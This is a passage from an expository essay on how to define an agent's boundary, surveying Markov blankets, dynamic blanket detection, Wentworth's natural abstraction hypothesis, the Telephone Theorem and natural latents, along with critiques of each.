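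Much of this criticism does not apply to Wentworth. He proposed from the start that the boundary exists only in a high-level model, so he did not mistake a feature of the model for a feature of the world. The hammer is also less of a problem for him, because he ignores the variables on which both sides act. But the objection that blankets depend on modelling choices does apply to his proposal. The summary changes with what counts as far away, and the modeller has to decide which variables belong to the agent. The objection would be stronger if he claimed that the world itself determines these choices.

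Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) reply to Bruineberg and colleagues in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, arguing that the two kinds of blanket lie on a continuum. A modeller can start with a blanket as a convenience and then add detail about real mechanisms, such as how a cell produces its own membrane. The modeller then makes more specific claims about the world, though still through a model. Wentworth's account of noise is a step in this direction, since an engineer could measure how much of a signal gets through a cable.

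### Detecting blankets that move

In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) tried to find moving boundaries from data. They support Friston's programme but accept that there are far too many blankets, because every small element of a system has one at every moment. They therefore added a form of Occam's razor, preferring the blankets that give the simplest description of the whole system's behaviour.

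Beck and Ramstead's algorithm labels each element at each moment as object, boundary or environment. Labels can change over time, but an element can't pass directly from object to environment. A few hidden variables summarise each group, and the object's variables can affect the environment's only through those of the boundary. The algorithm adjusts the labels and the hidden variables in turn until they fit the data. They ran it at least ten times on each problem and kept the best-scoring result.

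One test used a burning fuse. The algorithm usually labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the burning zone as its boundary, and it tracked both along the fuse until the flame went out. This answers the claim that blankets can't follow moving things, because the pieces of fuse that make up the flame keep changing. In some runs the algorithm labelled the burnt section as the object, but those solutions scored lower.

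The result was less clear for Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that pass momentum along when they collide. An older method with fixed blankets always found one object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object, whichever side they were on, and the stationary balls as the environment. In that solution, the boundary existed only for an instant at each collision. The next most common solution made the stationary balls the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. Both solutions match ways people see the toy, so simplicity narrowed the choice of boundary but did not settle it.

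In a simulation of particles that gather into something like a cell, the algorithm gave separate labels to the membrane and the nucleus, and new labels when either changed form. Beck and Ramstead warn that their version sorts systems sensibly but isn't reliable for prediction, partly because it treats all nonlinear behaviour as noise. They also deny that the labels have any metaphysical significance. The mathematics also has a gap. They treat a boundary with a known history as an outside force on two independent systems, but their equations allow the boundary to respond to both sides at once. This brings back the microphone problem unless the boundary's active and sensory parts are separate.

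*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) applies the algorithm to product design, treating the surface of a cup as the blanket. It notes that the method finds whichever blanket the data support best, with no guidance about what that blanket should mean or do. So even a method that located every object correctly would leave open which ones are agents.

### Rocks, candles and agents

*Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* gives the simplest counterexample to the idea that a blanket is enough for agency. A rock has reasonably clear boundaries, but it makes little sense to call it an agent. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) object similarly to theories that identify agency with persistence or a steady statistical state, since candles, pendulums and power grids may all have such states. In their theory, agency begins when a self-maintaining system also adjusts how it interacts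 with its surroundings in anticipation of possible futures. They regard Markov blankets as a modelling tool derived from this organisation.

Critch's definition has an extra condition, but the rock seems to meet it unless he restricts which rules count as decisions. The condition is that the boundary and viscera must together make decisions that keep the system going as a decision-maker. In his formal version, a decision rule predicts the next state of the viscera and the active boundary from the present state of the viscera and the whole boundary. The rule must remain accurate over time, which requires low infiltration. The rule "stay as you are" predicts a rock very well for centuries. Wentworth's requirement that an agent model itself and have preferences about its environment does exclude the rock, although he left optimisation undefined.

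These conditions concern what a system does over time. Demski emphasized the same thing in 2019 when he compared an agent to a flow through a fluid. A whirlpool, for example, keeps its shape while the water in it changes, so a list of molecules can't define it.

Wentworth starts with a single decision, which postpones the grasshopper problem. A grasshopper that makes only one decision can sit in a known place until it has made it, so a fixed set of cells is enough for the boundary. That set may no longer work for a second decision, because the first may have moved the grasshopper. If agents are persisting processes, as Demski thought, the boundary has to move from the beginning.

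Demski's view has its own difficulty with short-lived agents. A chess program that picks one move and shuts down seems to have made a choice, although it hardly persisted. Demski could answer that the persisting process was the learning that produced the program, but Wentworth had already argued that a description of an agent needn't mention its origins.

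## Whether the world fixes where the boundary lies

Modellers first propose a boundary and then test it against the abstraction condition. If only one boundary around an agent passed, all modellers would have to agree on where the agent ends, whatever they wanted the model for. Wentworth described one case in which a boundary that most people would draw fails the condition.

### Two copies of one program

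*Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, another of Wentworth's essays, starts with a standard puzzle about embedded agents. Two instances of an agent run from the same source code, both know this, and the outcome depends on what each does. They might be playing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Functional decision theory holds that each instance should act as if it were choosing for both, so it should cooperate. Wentworth suspected that he could reach a similar conclusion by asking where a modeller can draw the agent's boundary, rather than what the agent should do.

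A modeller who calls a running program an agent ignores its loops and function calls and keeps only the claim that its output maximises some objective, given its input. This abstraction is valid only if the ignored details are independent of the details of other parts of the world. Suppose two copies of a program share source code that makes both search their options in the same order, either first to last or last to first. The two orders are equally likely, and the order never affects the answer. Finding that one copy starts from the end raises the probability that the other does too from 50% to 100%, so a boundary around one copy leaks one bit of information. A boundary around both copies and their source code doesn't leak in this way, because the search order is then inside a single part.

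A commenter asked whether two stars that happened to be identical would also break the astronomer's abstraction. Wentworth replied that a chance match would not break it, just as two dice sometimes land on the same number and are still independent. The abstraction fails only if the details are systematically correlated, given what the modeller knows.

He hoped this approach would replace the question of whether a decision is optimal with the question of whether an agent model is valid. It would also explain why an agent might want to act at random. Randomness can make the details of one copy independent of the other's, so each copy can have its own box.

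Wentworth admitted two serious weaknesses. In the puzzle, the outcome depends on what the copies choose, not the order in which they search, so it isn't clear why either copy should care about the leak. His tentative answer was that an agent can't treat its own choice as already known, so the match in structure is useful evidence that the choices will match. He called this answer hand-wavy and the gap "honestly kind of embarrassing".

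The other weakness is that two programs can behave identically without sharing any structure, as when evolution arrives at the same design twice. Separate boxes around them then don't leak, even though the programs always choose alike. Wentworth deferred to Demski, who had argued that the theory should cover agents whose behaviour is correlated for a reason, but need not cover every coincidental match. That deals with coincidences, but convergent designs also match for a reason, since they solve the same problem.

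A modeller can also stop the leak by adding the search order to each copy's summary. Separate boxes then satisfy the condition again, so there are two agents instead of one. The condition therefore determines the boundary only if something else determines what a summary may contain.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth came to think that the world largely fixes where the boundary lies. In August 2020, his *Alignment By Default* defined a natural abstraction as a concept that summarises all the information about a thing that is relevant far away, without depending much on what counts as far away. The concept of a tree, his example, leaves out the positions of the molecules and the pattern of the bark, which don't matter at a distance.

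By April 2021, Wentworth was calling the wider claim the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he set out to test in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021). The hypothesis has two parts. The first is that for most physical systems, the information relevant far away can be summarized in far fewer dimensions than the system itself has, and that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same summaries.

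Wentworth didn't mention this hypothesis in his 2020 proposal about agents, but it would strengthen the proposal considerably, because if the world fixes the summaries, observers with different purposes should find the same agents. He soon began pursuing the connection. In episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022), he discussed a plan to use natural abstractions to understand agency, starting with bacteria and financial markets.

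The hypothesis allows minds to differ in which concepts they use. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, and an alien indifferent to the Earth's surface would have no concept of trees. In the comments under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth argued that values affect which abstractions a mind picks but not which ones are available. He expected the available ones to be roughly discrete, so that no other natural abstraction lies arbitrarily close to "tree". For agents, this would mean that one observer might treat a bee as the agent and another might treat the hive as the agent, but nobody would choose the hive minus a third of each bee.

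Wentworth suggested that the DNA sequence common to many similar trees could be a natural abstraction, but that much of the DNA of the last tree on a ruined Earth would not be, because it would not help predict anything far away. The summary therefore includes the structure the trees share, but each tree still has its own boundary. Treating the two copies of the program the same way would make them two agents, contrary to the earlier argument.

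The evidence for the hypothesis is suggestive. *Alignment By Default* pointed out that neural networks with different designs and training data often represent trees simply, for example through the activity of a single neuron. In slides for a talk, Wentworth added that something like the hypothesis must often hold for science to work as it does. He also tested the claim about dimensions on randomly generated networks of variables with linear relationships and Gaussian noise. According to a summary posted under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, two distant regions, each with 110 variables, shared information that had only about 3 to 10 dimensions. But people have no everyday concepts for parts of a random network, so the test couldn't show whether these low-dimensional summaries match human concepts.

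One commenter offered traditional Polynesian navigation as a counterexample. The sailors track their progress by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge, and the sailors struggled with Western maps. Wentworth could reply that the two groups picked different abstractions from the same set. This reply is consistent with his view, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute unless someone can list the set in advance.

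### The Telephone Theorem

In 2021 Wentworth proved a general result about which information can travel a long way. He named it the Telephone Theorem, after the game in which players whisper a message down a line.

Imagine a toaster surrounded by successive layers of air, each of which is a Markov blanket between everything inside it and everything outside. Call the state of the toaster M₀ and the states of the layers M₁, M₂ and so on. The mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) is the number of bits that layer n reveals about the toaster. It can never rise from one layer to the next, because whatever reaches a layer has come through the layer before. It also can't fall below zero. A quantity that never rises and has a floor must converge, so the loss at each step,

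I(M₀; Mₙ) − I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁)

shrinks to zero. In the limit, neighbouring layers contain the same information about the toaster, and an observer who reads either one will make the same predictions about it. If fₙ(Mₙ) stands for those predictions, then

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

with probability approaching 1. This is a deterministic constraint between the layers, and any information that no such constraint carries eventually disappears. In the relay example, the output bit survives because each copy must equal the one before, while the detail bit obeys no such rule.

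The layers can also be moments in time. Wentworth considers snapshots of a sealed box of gas. Chaotic collisions soon make the molecules' earlier positions useless for prediction. The energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same across snapshots, so they carry all the information that lasts. This explains why physicists describe a gas with a few such numbers.

A constraint need only become exact in the limit, so copies can be imperfect. Suppose someone cuts two strings to match the length of a first one, throws the first away, cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. Each cut has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. In a single line of copies, the standard deviation of the accumulated error would reach 10 cm after 100 cuts. But for the average length of all the strings in a generation, it stays below 1 cm, because the individual errors largely cancel.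 The constraint therefore applies to the average rather than to any single string.

One reader called the mathematics close to a tautology, since a message can't gain information on the way and can't keep losing it forever. That is a fair description of the proof, but Wentworth also makes a stronger claim. He argues that modellers can use the theorem to know what to look for, because constraints between neighbouring layers should be much easier to find than correlations across a whole system.

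Another reader objected that real channels correct errors. If you mishear a friend, you can ask her to repeat herself a week later, so information can disappear from one stage and return at a later one. The theorem still holds if the blanket includes the friend's memory, which kept the message. But then a blanket around a conversation must include everyone who could repeat it, so the blankets can't simply be successive layers of air.

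The theorem has a more basic limitation when applied to an agent's boundary. M₀ is whatever the modeller placed inside the first blanket, so the theorem is equally valid if the modeller starts with half a toaster.

### Natural latents

Wentworth later looked for a definition that doesn't depend on a series of blankets. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when two observers with different models of the world can translate each other's concepts. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations without being one of them, such as the bias of a die. Wentworth and Lorell call it natural if it satisfies two conditions over some set of observations:

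- Mediation: the observations are independent of one another given the latent.
- Redundancy: each observation is enough to determine the latent by itself.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately satisfies both. An observer can learn the temperature from any fairly large chunk of the gas, and once they know it, observing the molecules in one chunk gives them almost no further information about those in a distant chunk.

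Their main theorem concerns two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Bob may use any latent that fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂. Alice can be certain that Bob's latent determines hers if and only if hers is natural.

To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose X₁ and X₂ each reveal whether a gas is hot or cold. They always agree, so anything that explains all the dependence between them must also determine whether the gas is hot or cold. For the converse, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially explains its own connection with X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ as well, which is the redundancy condition.

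The theorem tolerates small errors. In one worked example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 tosses. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

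Wentworth's model of an agent fits this framework in a simple case. After 20 relays, the output bit is very nearly a natural latent between agent and environment, because it can be determined from either side alone and the two sides are almost independent given its value. Anyone else who models the same two sides and fully explains the dependence between them must use a variable that determines the output bit.

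The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. For an agent, that division is the boundary, so applying the theorem would require a method for choosing the parts, including parts that follow an agent as it moves.

The redundancy condition would also exclude many actions. Suppose a gardener's watering raises a seedling's chance of survival from 50% to 80%. The watering affects the garden and belongs in the agent summary, but nobody can tell from the garden a year later whether she did it. A natural latent also has no direction, so separating inputs from outputs would still require an intervention.

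A modeller could perhaps look for latents inside the agent instead, but using the genome as the latent would bring back the problem of the two copies. Nearly every cell in a grasshopper's body contains the grasshopper's genome, so the genome satisfies the redundancy condition over those cells. If the modeller defined the body as the set of cells that share a genome, identical twins would count as a single body.

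Wentworth and Lorell illustrate their theorems with gases, dice and processes that mix fast and slow changes, but don't discuss agent boundaries. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists related work by other participants in the boundary debate, including Eisenstat's theory of concepts, called condensation, and work by Garrabrant and others on causality between levels of abstraction.

### Observers with different goals

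If natural abstractions depend on the observer, the world can't fix the boundary by itself. Soto raised this objection in a conversation with Wentworth (*Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, 2024). Soto suggested that pressure is a useful concept only because people care about large-scale patterns, and that someone who cared about the position of one particle would have no use for it.

Wentworth disagreed about the particle. Because the gas is chaotic, only someone with extremely precise measurements could predict the particle's position better than pressure, temperature and volume allow. So those three numbers remain the best summary even for someone with an odd goal. Someone who wanted to know the tenth digit of the particle's position couldn't predict it at all, and would need no summary.

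Soto replied that the argument still depends on what the observer can measure. An observer with different senses might have different summaries, and Wentworth agreed. At a poker table, for instance, a colour-blind opponent who can't see a player blush would leave the blush out of her agent summary, while the other players would include it. The theorem about natural latents does not address this disagreement, because Alice and Bob already make the same predictions.

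Wentworth answered that capable minds tend to outgrow such differences. Some goals reward general knowledge, as in a game where the players learn how to win only near the end and have to gather resources and information in the meantime. A mind shaped by such goals would track many abstractions and could pick up new ones as needed. It could also build instruments, such as a thermal camera, to measure what it can't sense directly. Soto found this reasonable but wanted quantitative arguments for how far observers would converge.

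Soto drew the same conclusion about agency. He thought a system counts as an agent if an observer finds it useful to treat it as having intentions. A commenter objected that this leaves out the interesting question of why treating some systems that way predicts them so well. The commenter believed the answer lies in the systems, which would give observers less freedom to decide what counts as an agent than Soto's definition suggests. Soto allowed that observers who had learned enough might come to agree.

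### The choice of variables

In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, three AI safety researchers who had worked through Wentworth's theory in detail, objected that its results depend on how a modeller divides a system into variables. Suppose a coin toss places two particles either both near +10 cm or both near −10 cm on a line, each with an independent Gaussian error of 1 cm. Either particle's position reveals the result of the toss, so the result is a natural latent to a very good approximation. A physicist might instead describe the same particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. The centre of mass still reveals the result, but the distance gives no information about it. These two variables are independent, so no interesting natural latent connects them.

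Wentworth replied that physics is local. Because causes act between neighbouring regions, modellers have a strong reason to use one variable, or group of variables, for each small patch of space and time. He saw no reason to expect an evolving creature's senses to measure quantities that combine values from distant patches. Jenner remained sceptical because physicists regularly use centres of mass, and because a series of local changes of variable can add up to one that isn't local.

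Locality would at least rule out some of the stranger agents that Garrabrant's factorisations allow, such as an agent defined by whether two distant switches match. But an agent's boundary is a grouping of patches, and locality doesn't determine which patches to group together. For example, a box around a grasshopper is as local as a box around the grasshopper and its leaf.

### What the mathematics delivers

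Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shared Wentworth's hope for a theory of natural abstractions but thought he had oversold his results. Soares's 2023 review focused on a theorem about redundant information, which describes a process that repeatedly picks one variable, discards its value and draws a new one based on all the others. Someone who forgot the width of one window in an office block, for example, could recover it from the other windows. Wentworth claimed that the information this process preserves accounts for all long-range dependence among the variables.

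Soares found a counterexample in which the same variable appeared repeatedly in the sequence. Wentworth answered that the variables had to be distinct, so the theorem needed infinitely many of them. Soares then constructed a case where the infinite result wasn't the limit of the finite ones. Because the world contains only finitely many windows, he considered this fatal to the theorem, at least until someone repaired it.

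Chan, Lang and Jenner made a similar complaint about the Telephone Theorem. The speed of a spinning gear matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy, so a theorem about infinite distance doesn't explain why people have the concept of a gear's speed. They also objected to Wentworth's claim to have more or less proved that the world has low-dimensional summaries, since a deterministic constraint can have any number of dimensions. Wentworth conceded that he had been overexcited in making that claim and had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite systems.

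The 2025 theorems answer much of the complaint about infinity. They apply to as few as two variables and bound the error. The bound gets worse as the number of observations grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping them, for example by treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500. But they note that a natural latent doesn't always exist, even approximately. A biologist would have to measure whether there is one between a grasshopper and the meadow around it.
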